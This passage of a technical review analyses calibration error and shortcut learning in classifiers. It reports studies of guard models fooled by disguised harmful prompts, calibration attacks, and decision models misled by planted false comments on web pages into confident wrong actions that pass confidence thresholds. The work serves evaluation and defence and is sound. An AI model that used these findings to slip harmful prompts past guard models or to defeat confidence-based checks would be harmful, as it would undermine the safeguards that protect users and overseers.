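| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% |
| Average | 37.2% | 50.8% |

The three models with the lowest ECE on plain prompts were much worse calibrated on disguised ones. The other three were already so badly calibrated on plain prompts that the disguise made little difference or coincided with a lower ECE. The paper gives the average for disguised prompts as 54.0%, which is the average of the figures without WildGuard.

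All 239 plain prompts are unsafe, and a test set with only one class creates calibration error by itself. Suppose a perfectly calibrated guard model gives 100 prompts a 0.8 probability of being unsafe, and 80 of them are. A test set that includes only those 80 would show 100% accuracy at 0.8 confidence, making the model look underconfident. Any "safe" verdicts on an all-unsafe set would be wrong. The ECE on such a set is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated the model would be on a normal mix of prompts.

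WildGuard has an ECE of 34.9% on the disguised set despite an F1 score of 92.8%. How much of that ECE is underconfidence depends on the split between safe and unsafe prompts, which the paper does not state. If all 602 prompts are unsafe, WildGuard missed 13.4% of them, and at least 21.5 points of the ECE must be underconfidence. If half were safe, the same F1 score would imply an error rate of at most 7.8%, and at least 27.1 points would be underconfidence.

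That much underconfidence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. On another set of prompts, most of WildGuard's predictions had 90% to 100% confidence, and Liu and colleagues call the model overconfident.

The recalibration results add to the doubt. One method, contextual calibration, divides the guard model's probabilities by those it returns for a blank prompt. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 199. Every prompt that WildGuard flagged before the correction would then have a confidence of at least 99.5%. If all the prompts are unsafe, those classifications are correct and add almost nothing to ECE, while the 13.4% of prompts that it missed can add at most 13.4 points. The corrected ECE should therefore be below 14%, but the paper reports 26.2%.

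Either the set contains many safe prompts, which would make the underconfidence even larger, or the F1 score and the ECE were calculated from different predictions. These two numbers are too doubtful to use as an example of an accurate guard model with unreliable confidence.

Of the recalibration methods, only temperature scaling lowered the average ECE, and only slightly. Averaged over the six models, ECE on the seven ordinary prompt sets was 21.1% without correction, 20.5% with temperature scaling and 21.5% with contextual calibration. Batch calibration, which uses the model's average prediction over the whole test set as its reference, raised it to 25.7%. Temperature scaling was at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small set of prompts and applied it to the others.

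Contextual calibration, described as impressively effective for prompts, lowered the average ECE of five models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%, which cancels the gain. The method shifts all of a model's verdicts in the same direction, so whether it helps depends on the mix of prompts. It shifts WildGuard's verdicts towards "unsafe", which reduced ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on the plain harmful prompts but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a set in which most prompts were safe. Aegis-Guard-Defensive classifies a blank prompt as unsafe, so the correction shifts its verdicts towards "safe", and its ECE on disguised prompts rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

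In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues found what looks like a natural shortcut. They used three versions of Llama-Guard to classify blank answers, which can't be harmful, to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. Llama-Guard3 gave blank answers an average 62.9% probability of being safe when the prompt was safe, but only 16.4% when the prompt was unsafe. Harmful prompts were probably paired with harmful answers in its training data, so its rating of the answer depended partly on the prompt.

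All these guard models date from 2023 and 2024, and their successors may be calibrated quite differently.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the label

An attacker can also make small changes to an input that shift a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. Obadinma and colleagues describe four forms of these calibration attacks. The table shows their effect on ResNet-50, an image classifier that correctly labelled 88.1% of the test images from CIFAR-100.

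| Aim of the attack | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Lower all confidence | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Raise all confidence | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Lower it on correct predictions, raise it on wrong ones | 50.2% | 60.6% |
| Set it at random | 51.4% | 55.8% |

Raising the confidence did the least harm because the classifier made few mistakes. The ECE of 12.4% is close to the classifier's error rate of 11.9%, which is roughly the highest ECE that overconfidence can produce. The same attack improved ECE in four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset in the main experiments. In all four, the classifier had been underconfident, so raising its confidence brought it closer to its accuracy. Someone monitoring only ECE would have mistaken these attacks for improvements.

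These experiments used images, where an attacker can change many pixels by amounts that people hardly notice. An attacker can't adjust words so finely, so the figures may not apply to text. Confidence also can't fall as far in a misinformation detector with two labels, where the minimum is 0.5, as in a classifier with 100 labels, where it can fall to nearly 0.01. If the detector is right 82% of the time, lowering every confidence to 0.5 gives an ECE of 32%.

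A calibration attack and a spurious-correlation attack can produce the same ECE but affect a moderator very differently. A calibration attack leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, so a moderator who ignores the confidence scores is unaffected. Ignoring them doesn't help against a spurious-correlation attack, because it makes the labels themselves wrong.

The attack on a shortcut also changes what the confidence means. The two-cue detector's score still reflects how strongly the tone suggests a label, but that label is now wrong. Restoring the original scores would completely undo a calibration attack, but it would do little against the spurious-correlation attack, which barely changes them.

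### Errors that pass a confidence threshold

The models in Delaunay's audit, which choose from a fixed set of answers without writing out their reasoning, had fairly low calibration errors on a test for word-overlap shortcuts. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four fast decision models of this kind against deliberate deception: two versions of TypeSafe AI's Jev, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. The models had to operate a web page, which is very different from moderation, but like a detector, they output a choice with a confidence.

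Li and colleagues built 1,440 artificial pages. Each contained some numbers or a sum, a comment from an outsider, and two to four buttons with possible answers. The model had to click the correct answer, for instance to say whether one number was larger than another. Every page came in three versions. The comment was neutral in the first, asserted a wrong answer in the second, and gave a false interpretation of the numbers or symbols in the third. The numbers and the correct answer were the same in all three. Each cell below gives accuracy, mean confidence and ECE in percent.

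| Model | Neutral comment | False answer | False interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8 / 93.0 / 2.2 | 36.8 / 83.4 / 47.2 | 36.6 / 76.0 / 41.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5 / 95.4 / 1.7 | 80.5 / 86.5 / 6.9 | 27.2 / 79.9 / 52.8 |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0 / 76.6 / 3.4 | 33.8 / 79.4 / 45.7 | 45.0 / 54.8 / 11.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6 / 90.4 / 3.3 | 43.0 / 89.3 / 46.9 | 40.4 / 79.0 / 38.6 |

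Mean confidence fell in seven of the eight cases, usually by much less than accuracy, as the two-cue detector predicts. The exception was Luna Decisions, whose confidence rose by almost three points when the comment asserted a false answer. For Jev 1.13, a comment asserting a false answer moved the signed gap from −2 to +47 points. The loss of accuracy alone would have added 58 points, but the drop in confidence offset about 10 of them.

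Li and colleagues also asked whether a confidence threshold would have caught the errors. They took the pages that a model had answered correctly with the neutral comment and sorted the outcomes after the comment changed. They divided correct answers by whether the probability of the correct answer had fallen, but the table combines these two groups. They divided wrong answers into those with confidence below 0.8, where a threshold of 0.8 would stop the action, and those with confidence of at least 0.8, where the action would pass.

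| Model | Comment | Still right | Wrong, stopped | Wrong, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | False answer | 38.6% | 15.2% | 46.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | False interpretation | 36.5% | 20.9% | 42.6% |
| Jev 1.14 | False answer | 82.4% | 9.1% | 8.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | False interpretation | 26.9% | 23.3% | 49.9% |
| Luna Decisions | False answer | 40.0% | 23.1% | 36.9% |
| Luna Decisions | False interpretation | 52.6% | 39.8% | 7.6% |
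| Microsoft Decision-1 | False answer | 45.5% | 8.2% | 46.3% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | False interpretation | 41.2% | 18.6% | 40.3% |

In six of the eight cases, the threshold missed more errors than it stopped. In every case, the comments lowered the probability of the correct answer on at least 87% of these pages. But when a model was wrong, it often put most of the lost probability on the attacker's answer, and the threshold depends only on the highest probability.

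Raising the confidence threshold made the remaining decisions less reliable. On all 1,440 pages with a false answer, Jev 1.13 made 924 decisions with a confidence of at least 0.8, of which 696 (75%) were wrong. At a threshold of 0.95, 464 of the remaining 484 decisions (96%) were wrong. The stricter threshold removed a third of the errors but more than nine tenths of the correct decisions. On pages with a neutral comment, the same change lowered the error rate from 0.7% to 0.2%, so a developer who tested only those pages would conclude that a stricter threshold is safer.

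The results by difficulty suggest why wrong answers can be so confident. With a false interpretation, Jev 1.13 had an ECE of 68% on the easiest pages and 20% on the hardest. A model that does simple arithmetic well also does it well from a false premise, so its confidence may reflect how easy the calculation is rather than whether the premise is true. With a false answer, its ECE was instead 23% on the easiest pages and 74% on the hardest, where the model was less able to check the answer.

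Telling the models to ignore outside information helped most of them. It reduced the ECE of Jev 1.13 to 3.7% with false answers and 2.2% with false interpretations, though Luna Decisions still had an ECE of 34.8% with false answers. Telling the models to weigh outside claims carefully against the original numbers was less dependable. It lowered the ECE of Jev 1.13 with false answers to 21.7% but raised it with false interpretations from 41.1% to 45.3%. A detector that uses comments as evidence can't ignore them, and a moderator would want it to weigh them carefully.

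Li and colleagues found a much larger gain in accuracy by switching to a model that writes out brief reasoning before it answers. On a sample of 48 tasks, each with both kinds of false comment, Luna Decisions answered 38.5% correctly when told to be careful. The chat version of GPT-6 Luna, built on the same base model, answered 95.8% correctly with fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average. It still answered 68.8% correctly with reasoning switched off, so more than half of the gain came from something other than written reasoning. The comparison measured only accuracy and response time, which rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds, so it is unknown whether the chat version's confidence would be any more reliable.

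These pages were a severe test because the attacker knew the correct answer to every question and wrote each comment to favour a particular wrong one. Wan and colleagues altered comments without regard to the label. That difference probably explains much of why ECE rose by tens of points on these pages but by less than two in their study.

### The manipulations compared

The table sets these results beside those for planted shortcuts in *Truth over Tricks*, using the detectors trained on sentiment, tone or word choice.

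| Study | What changes, and when | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Truth over Tricks* | The pairing of style and label, between training and test | Falls from 77–80% to 6–19% | Reported to rise | At least 31% |
| Wan and colleagues | Comments under a post, after training | Falls by 2–9% of its original value | Not reported | Changes by −0.1 to +1.5 points |
| Liu and colleagues | The wording of harmful prompts, after training | Not reported (F1 only) | Not reported | 51% on average, against 37% for plain harmful prompts |
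| Obadinma and colleagues | Fine details of a picture, after training | Stays the same | Rises or falls, as the attacker chooses | Rises from 5% to as much as 61% (ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100) |
| Li and colleagues | A comment beside the evidence, after training | Falls from 79–96% to 27–80% | Falls in seven of eight cases | Rises from 2–3% to 7–53% |

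## Why a low calibration error does not rule out shortcuts

A low ECE on ordinary test data shows that a detector's confidence roughly matches its accuracy on texts like those in the test set. Moderators can rely on that result after release only if the mix of texts stays the same, and a detector that uses a shortcut is very sensitive to changes in that mix.

### What the average hides

The two-cue detector combines an encyclopedia check that is right for 80% of posts with a tone cue that is right for 99%. Its ECE is exactly 0 on posts like those in training. The table splits these posts by whether tone points to the true label.

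| Posts | Share | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 99% | 100% | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Misaligned | 1% | 0% | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| All | 100% | 99% | 0.990 | 0 |

The detector is always right on aligned posts, so its confidence there is slightly too low. It is always wrong on misaligned posts, where its confidence is far too high. Aligned posts are 99 times as common, so the small errors on them offset the large errors on misaligned posts. The errors cancel in ECE because it takes absolute values only after averaging within each bin, and both kinds of post occur at each of the detector's two confidence levels.

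If misaligned posts, such as calm false ones and furious true ones, grow from 1% to 20% of the total, accuracy drops from 99% to 80%. Mean confidence falls only from 0.990 to 0.986, so the ECE rises to 0.186. The gap between confidence and accuracy is largest at the lower confidence level, where confidence is still 0.961 but the detector is now right only half the time.

A larger test set would not help, because pooled ECE only gets closer to 0 with more data. Calculating ECE separately for aligned and misaligned posts can reveal the shortcut with very little data. A test set of 1,000 posts contains about ten misaligned ones. A detector that used only the encyclopedia check would have about a one in ten million chance of getting all ten wrong, so that result would be strong evidence of a shortcut. The hard part is knowing to group the posts by both tone and label. Grouping them by tone alone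 does not reveal the shortcut, because the detector is perfectly calibrated on angry posts and on calm posts.

### The Reliability Paradox study

In December 2024, Bihani and Rayz made the stronger claim that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five pretrained language models, including BERT and DeBERTa, on eight classification tasks and averaged the results over five runs.

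To identify predictions based on shortcuts, they first found the three tokens that contributed most to each prediction. They used integrated gradients, a method that tracks how the model's output responds as a blank input gradually turns into the real text. They also scored how strongly each token $w$ goes with each label $y$, using local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

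A token scores highly if it often appears with a label and makes that label more likely. Bihani and Rayz counted a prediction as shortcut-cued when its most influential tokens also scored in the top 5% for the predicted label. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Number of labels | Shortcut-cued predictions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | More than two | 92–97% | 0.01 |
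| Sentiment of tweets | More than two | 73–85% | 0.02–0.09 |
| Emotion in tweets | More than two | 68–79% | 0.03–0.11 |
| Types of question (TREC) | More than two | 85–97% | 0.02–0.39 |
| Grammatical acceptability (COLA) | Two | 51–67% | 0.11–0.22 |
| Irony in tweets | Two | 72–86% | 0.14–0.35 |
| Hate speech in tweets | Two | 92–95% | 0.36–0.48 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Two | 84–89% | 0.44–0.47 |

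By this measure, models that rely heavily on shortcuts can have a very low ECE, as on AG News, or a high one, as on hate speech. BERT on TREC has the highest share in the study, 97.4%, and an ECE of 0.39.

These figures don't support the claim that better-calibrated models use more shortcuts. If the claim were true, models with a lower ECE would have a higher share of shortcut-cued predictions within each task. The correlation between the two is negative, as expected, for three tasks (COLA, SST-2 and tweet sentiment) but positive for four. On AG News all five models have the same ECE, so the correlation can't be computed. Bihani and Rayz also rely on the ratio of F1 to the share of shortcut-cued predictions, but that ratio rises whenever a model becomes more accurate, whatever cues it uses.

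A programming error could also have inflated the ECEs for hate speech, which would make the contrast with AG News less reliable. The four tasks with two labels have the four highest average ECEs, and the values for SST-2 are so hard to reconcile with the models' high F1 scores that such an error seems likely.

The definition of a shortcut is also too broad. In the paper's example "This is awesome!", both "awesome" and the exclamation mark count as shortcuts for positive sentiment. Under Wang and Culotta's all-else-equal test, "awesome" is a genuine cue, because replacing it with "awful" would change the correct label. Bihani and Rayz acknowledge that "awesome" is a more dependable cue than an exclamation mark, and that words such as "President" can be genuine cues for world news, but they still include these words in their count. Any score based only on association with the label will rank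 good genuine cues near the top.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested words of this kind more directly with BERT classifiers trained on SST-2 and on IMDB, another collection of film reviews. Statistical tests flagged ten word-based features in each dataset, and five in SST-2 and eight in IMDB were common enough to test further. Rewriting reviews to remove a feature while keeping their sentiment changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average, and no change was statistically significant. A classifier that responds to meaning should behave this way when "great" replaces "awesome". The test covered only one type of model and one training run, but it suggests that many of the 84–89% of SST-2 predictions in the table are not based on shortcuts in any useful sense.

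Bihani and Rayz also write that ECE does not penalise accurate but underconfident predictions, but its formula does penalise underconfidence unless overconfident errors in the same bin cancel it, as they do for the two-cue detector. The confusion may come partly from the paper's definition of an underconfident prediction as a correct one with below-average confidence. Every calibrated classifier makes many of these, because 70% of its predictions at confidence 0.7 should be correct.

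The paper's more modest conclusion, that a low ECE does not guarantee a reliable decision rule, is still right, but the arithmetic of the two-cue detector supports it better than these experiments do.

### Calibration in several environments

A stricter test can repair part of the inference from low ECE to reliability. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, require a classifier to be calibrated separately in every environment, meaning every source of data, such as a hospital or an online forum:

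$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f(X) = p,\ E = e\,] = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } e$$

Here $f(X)$ is the predicted probability of "fake", $Y$ is 1 for a fake post and 0 for a real one, and $E$ is the environment. Suppose a classifier gives some patients at two hospitals a 0.9 probability of being ill, but 85% of those patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other. The features behind that score predict illness differently at the two hospitals, so the classifier may be using an unstable correlation.

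A developer can test the two-cue detector this way if the shortcut's strength varies. Suppose they train it on equal numbers of posts from two forums. The encyclopedia check is right for 80% of posts on each forum, but tone matches the label in 99% of posts on forum A and 90% on forum B. The detector's input doesn't include the forum, so it learns the average match rate for tone, 94.5%.

| Test posts | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
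|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A | 99% | 0.950 | 0.040 |
| Forum B | 90% | 0.940 | 0.040 |
| Both forums together | 94.5% | 0.945 | 0 |

The pooled ECE is 0 again, but the detector is underconfident on forum A and overconfident on forum B. A thousand labelled posts from each forum would be enough to show this. On forum A, a calibrated detector with these scores would get about 950 of the 1,000 posts right, give or take 6 or 7, but this one gets 990 right.

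A detector that uses tone can't pass the test in both forums. An angry post that contradicts the encyclopedia has a 99.7% chance of being fake on forum A and a 97.3% chance on forum B, so a single score can't match both. A detector that uses only the encyclopedia check passes with a confidence of 0.80. Wald and colleagues study almost the same example and find that their method recovers the best classifier that ignores the unstable cue. A classifier that gives every post the same probability also passes, so evaluators need to check accuracy as well.

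For more general data, Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier gives no weight to spurious features if it is calibrated in more than $2d$ environments, where $d$ is the number of spurious features. The theorem assumes that the features follow a normal distribution for each label, that the share of positive labels is the same in every environment, that the environments differ enough, and that there is enough data to eliminate sampling error. The number of environments alone makes the theorem hard to apply to text. If 300 of the numbers in a text embedding were spurious, the theorem would require more than 600 forums. Wald and colleagues treat the theorem as a motivation for their method, not a full justification.

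In practice, the forums also need equal shares of fake posts. If only 10% of posts on a forum are fake, just 31% of the posts that contradict the encyclopedia are fake, even though the check is still right for 80% of posts. A detector that uses no shortcut would therefore fail the test on that forum. An evaluator can avoid this false alarm by reweighting the test posts so that every forum has the same share of fake ones.

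The test worked well on a planted shortcut in images. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models to classify handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label more reliably in some training environments than in others. The models' average ECE across those environments had a correlation of −0.92 with their accuracy on test images where the colour cue was reversed. Group-wise calibration can therefore help detect a shortcut even when it is present in every available environment, as long as its strength varies.

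The evidence from text is weaker. Wald and colleagues used demographic groups as environments on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 63.7%, and fine-tuning with a penalty for calibration error in each group raised this to 80.4%. The paper's text describes these figures as worst-case performance, but the table's caption describes them as average group accuracy. Either way, an ordinary calibration correction fitted to all groups together reached 77.0%. That correction cannot change which of two comments scores higher, so it can only have improved the result by moving the threshold between the labels. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence that the method removed a shortcut.

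### Calibration in many subgroups

A related condition, multicalibration, requires calibration in many overlapping subgroups of the data. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call a predictor $\alpha$-multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, within each group, every predicted probability is within $\alpha$ of the true average for the cases that receive it, apart from a small share of cases. They developed this condition to protect people from discrimination. A bank's model could be calibrated for a disadvantaged community by giving everybody in it the same low probability of repaying a loan, which would harm those who could repay. Multicalibration prevents this if the model can identify those people from their data.

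Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a predictor multicalibrated to within $\alpha$ exists if each group contains at least a share $\gamma$ of the population and a circuit of size $s$ can compute who belongs to it. The predictor's size is at most proportional to $s/(\alpha^4\gamma)$. They also give an algorithm that learns one from labelled examples, and its running time grows linearly with the number of groups. Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, because the algorithm can start from an existing predictor and return one with no higher squared error.

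Misaligned posts don't qualify as such a group, because nobody can identify them without the labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain this restriction with a ten-day forecast that gives a 0.8 chance of rain every day in one city and 0.2 in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast is as good as anyone could expect, but it looks badly wrong on the two dry days in the rainy city. A detector that uses only the encyclopedia check would also look badly wrong if someone judged it on the posts where the check is wrong. A failure on a group defined by the labels therefore shows which cue the detector relies on, but someone still has to decide whether that cue is legitimate.

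Without forum labels, multicalibration can't detect the two-cue detector's shortcut on data from a single forum. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out that the best possible predictor on a distribution is always multicalibrated for groups defined by the input alone. The two-cue detector is the best possible predictor given its two cues, so it assigns the correct probability to every combination of tone and encyclopedia check. If the data record which forum each post came from, and each forum's posts form one of the groups, multicalibration includes the test of Wald and colleagues and can find the shortcut.

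Wu and colleagues restore the connection with shortcuts by letting groups depend on the label as well. Their groups are weights $h(x, y)$, and a multicalibrated predictor must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\,h(X, Y)\,(Y - p) \mid f(X) = p\,] = 0$$

for each weight function and every predicted probability $p$. The relevant weights are density ratios, meaning how common a text with a given label is in a possible future distribution divided by how common it is now. If misaligned posts grow from 1% to 20%, each of them gets a weight of 20 and each aligned post a weight of about 0.81. The two-cue detector fails this condition, while the detector that uses only the encyclopedia check meets it. Wu and colleagues prove that meeting the condition for a set of environments is equivalent to having scores that no further adjustment could improve in any of them.

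An evaluator can use these weights to estimate, without collecting new data, how the detector would perform after a shift. The estimate depends heavily on the few misaligned posts in the test set, since each counts 20 times. The condition becomes impossible to meet if the set of weights is too large. For example, using the label itself as a weight would require every prediction to be perfect.

All these tests depend on somebody choosing the environments, groups or weights. Developers can test directly for a shortcut they already suspect, such as tone, but they may never split the data in a way that exposes one they don't suspect. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method used at Meta that makes the choice easier. It needs only a list of features, such as a user's age and country, so nobody has to define groups such as "adults in the US". The algorithm adds the detector's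 prediction to these features and fits decision trees to find regions where the prediction is too high or too low. It corrects those predictions and repeats the process until the loss on held-out data stops improving.

Tax and colleagues report that Meta uses the method in hundreds of models. Across more than 120 models on one internal platform, it improved ECE for 86.0% and log loss for 88.7%. This shows that developers can calibrate many subgroups at scale, but it only partly answers the objection. The method can correct for tone only if someone measures it and includes it as a feature. Even then, the trees would have nothing to correct in the two-cue detector's predictions on data from one forum, because the probabilities there are already right for both angry and calm posts.

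### A shortcut behind near-perfect scores

A shortcut can be a feature no one would think to measure. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten datasets for detectors of machine-written scientific text. Three of the datasets contain abstracts from arXiv. The human-written abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the machine-written ones were mostly single blocks of text. In one dataset, checking for a double space classified 99% of the abstracts correctly.

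Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a RoBERTa model on each dataset. On the three sets of abstracts, its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) was between 0.995 and 0.997. On each of four datasets without the formatting difference, its macro-F1 fell to 0.333, the score a detector gets on balanced data by giving every text the same label.

These scores show that ordinary test data can reveal little about reliance on shortcuts. An F1 of 0.996 on balanced data means an error rate of about 0.4%, so overconfidence could add at most 0.004 to the ECE. If mean confidence were 0.99, the total ECE could be at most about 0.014. On the datasets without the formatting difference, accuracy would be 50%, and the same mean confidence would give an ECE of at least 0.49.

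DeBERTa could not use the shortcut because its tokenizer discards line breaks and repeated spaces. The model scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the same abstracts. A developer who compared the two models on ordinary test data would choose RoBERTa.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tested three public detectors that had not trained on these datasets. They changed the line breaks, spacing and punctuation style of machine-written texts to match human ones, without changing any words. As a control, they reformatted the same texts in the style typical of machine-written ones. For the detector released with the HC3 dataset, human formatting reversed 42–58% of correct decisions on the arXiv abstracts, after subtracting the effect of the control. The paper's own abstract gives 20–27% as the share of correct decisions reversed for this detector, but that range corresponds to the average drop in its score for "machine-written",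 which was 0.20 to 0.27.

The higher percentages count only the machine-written abstracts that the HC3 detector had recognised, 32–44% of the total, so the reversed decisions amount to about 14–21% of all machine-written abstracts. The effect seems to come from formatting, since it reversed direction in a fourth dataset where line breaks were more common in machine-written texts. RADAR, a detector trained to resist paraphrasing, showed almost no average change in score on the arXiv abstracts.

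A simple check could have raised suspicion of a shortcut before anyone trained a detector. Voznyuk and Grabovoy fitted a logistic regression to 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the number of line breaks, and no words. It scored between 0.951 and 0.997 on the arXiv abstracts. Across the ten datasets, its score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with how strongly the HC3 detector relied on formatting. The score did not predict how well detectors trained on one dataset would perform on others. A high score is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but detectors may still fail to generalise when the score is low.

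### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Automated searches are meant to find groups that an evaluator would not think of. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) looked for tokens that strongly affect a model's predictions, then compared predictions across several text collections to separate genuine tokens from spurious ones. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this assumes at least one collection is free of the shortcut. Datasets whose labels were collected in the same way may all contain it.

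In Ravuru and Srivastava's own method, UNMASK, a language model reads unlabelled training texts and writes each surface pattern it proposes as a short program that returns true or false. UNMASK keeps patterns that correlate with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often for texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. After this check, it removes the pattern to test whether the classifier relies on it. In a manual check of 100 texts with patterns removed, the original label was still correct for 94.

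UNMASK found ten patterns in MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". That pattern made the odds of the "contradiction" label ten times as high, so it would have looked like one of the most dangerous shortcuts based on training data statistics alone.

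UNMASK also found ten patterns in CivilComments, six of which contained words for demographic groups. Those six patterns covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled, although UNMASK had no access to the labels. By comparison, the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults and covered none of the groups. Insults are genuine cues for toxicity, so ranking words by their association with the label had the same weakness here as in the study by Bihani and Rayz.

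The patterns can be used to group texts for measuring ECE, because a text that contains a pattern but has the opposite label is misaligned. Ravuru and Srivastava instead used them to retrain BERT's final layer on equal numbers of texts from each combination of pattern and label. This raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

UNMASK can only find shortcuts that a short program can recognise. It should be able to find a double space or an unusual number of line breaks. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style, so it would probably miss a tone like that in the two-cue detector unless particular words marked that tone.

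## What recalibration and retraining can repair

A detector that relies on a shortcut mislabels misaligned posts, and its confidence does not reflect these errors. Recalibration adjusts the confidence of a trained detector, usually with little extra work. Retraining changes how much weight the detector gives to each cue. A method may correct the confidence without fixing any of the wrong labels, or correct the labels and leave the confidence far off.

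### One temperature for every post

Temperature scaling never changes a predicted label. Developers normally choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The two-cue detector is already calibrated on validation data that contain its shortcut, so the best temperature is 1 and scaling leaves its confidence unchanged. If tone then reverses on every post, the detector still has an accuracy of 0% and a mean confidence of 0.97.

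Refitting the temperature on labelled examples of the reversed posts would not help much either. Accuracy would stay at 0% at any temperature, and confidence can't fall below 0.5, so the ECE can't fall below 0.5. The ECE gets close to 0.5 only when the temperature is so high that every post has a confidence of about 0.5, which makes the confidence scores useless to a moderator.

Temperature scaling repairs scores that have grown too large during training. If training had doubled all the scores of the two-cue detector, a temperature of 2 fitted on ordinary validation data would return them to their original size. On fully reversed posts, however, this would lower mean confidence only from 0.999 to 0.97, because most of the overconfidence there comes from the weight the detector gives to tone, not from the doubling.

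Temperature scaling is more likely to help when the reversal is partial. Suppose 20% of posts are misaligned and the developer has labelled examples of the new mix. The two cues agree on 68% of posts, where confidence is 0.997 and accuracy is 0.941. They disagree on the other 32%, where confidence is 0.961 and accuracy is 0.5. These gaps give an ECE of 0.186.

To match these accuracies, the log-odds would have to fall from 5.98 to 2.77 where the cues agree and from 3.21 to 0 where they disagree. Dividing by a temperature of 2.16 corrects the log-odds where the cues agree, but no temperature can reduce 3.21 to 0. This temperature gives the lowest possible ECE, 0.101, but leaves the posts with conflicting cues at a confidence of 0.82. Cross-entropy is lowest at a temperature of about 3.0, where the ECE is slightly higher, at 0.12.

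Temperature scaling shrinks the contributions of both cues. At a temperature of 2.16, the contribution of tone falls from 4.595 to 2.13, still too much for a cue that is now right only 80% of the time. The contribution of the encyclopedia check falls from 1.386 to 0.64, although the check is as reliable as before. Reducing only the contribution of tone, to 1.386, gives log-odds of 2.77 when the cues agree and 0 when they disagree. The resulting confidences are 0.941 and 0.5, so the detector is calibrated again.

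With 20% misaligned posts, this correction doesn't improve accuracy, because two equally reliable cues are together right 80% of the time, just as tone alone was. It does improve accuracy once tone becomes less reliable than the encyclopedia check:

| Misaligned posts | Accuracy at any temperature | ECE, no repair | Lowest ECE with one temperature | Corrected log-odds for tone | Accuracy after correcting tone |
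|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.186 | 0.101 | 1.386 | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.382 | 0.198 | 0.405 | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.479 | 0.239 | 0 | 80% |

Correcting the weight of tone brings the ECE to 0 in every row, but the right weight depends on how many posts will be misaligned, which a developer can't know in advance. The cautious choice is to give tone no weight. The detector then has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 80% no matter how tone changes, but on ordinary test data this is 19 percentage points less accurate than the original detector, which was right 99% of the time.

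### Recalibration in an audit of fast decision models

Delaunay tested temperature scaling in his audit of fast decision models. The relevant test is again HANS, the set of sentence pairs on which word overlap is misleading.

The smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, was right on 66.3% of the 300 pairs, with a mean confidence of 0.876. The table gives accuracy and ECE on HANS for all five decision models and for Gemma4-8B, an ordinary language model, in two of the three modes Delaunay ran it in. Platt scaling is like temperature scaling but also fits an offset as well as a factor.

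| Model | Accuracy | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 66.3% | 0.213 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Tev1-4B | 93.3% | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Nimble-9B | 89.3% | 0.087 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 92.3% | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Clef-27B | 94.0% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Gemma4-8B, single token | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
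| Gemma4-8B, structured answer | 54.0% | 0.378 | 0.168 | 0.049 |

For Tev1-0.8B, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.213 to 0.042. With 300 pairs, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly that size by chance, so scaling seems to have removed nearly all the measurable calibration error.

Delaunay fitted the temperature using five-fold cross-fitting, which means splitting the data into five parts, fitting on four and applying the result to the fifth. This keeps the pairs used for fitting separate from those used for measurement, but both sets apparently come from HANS.

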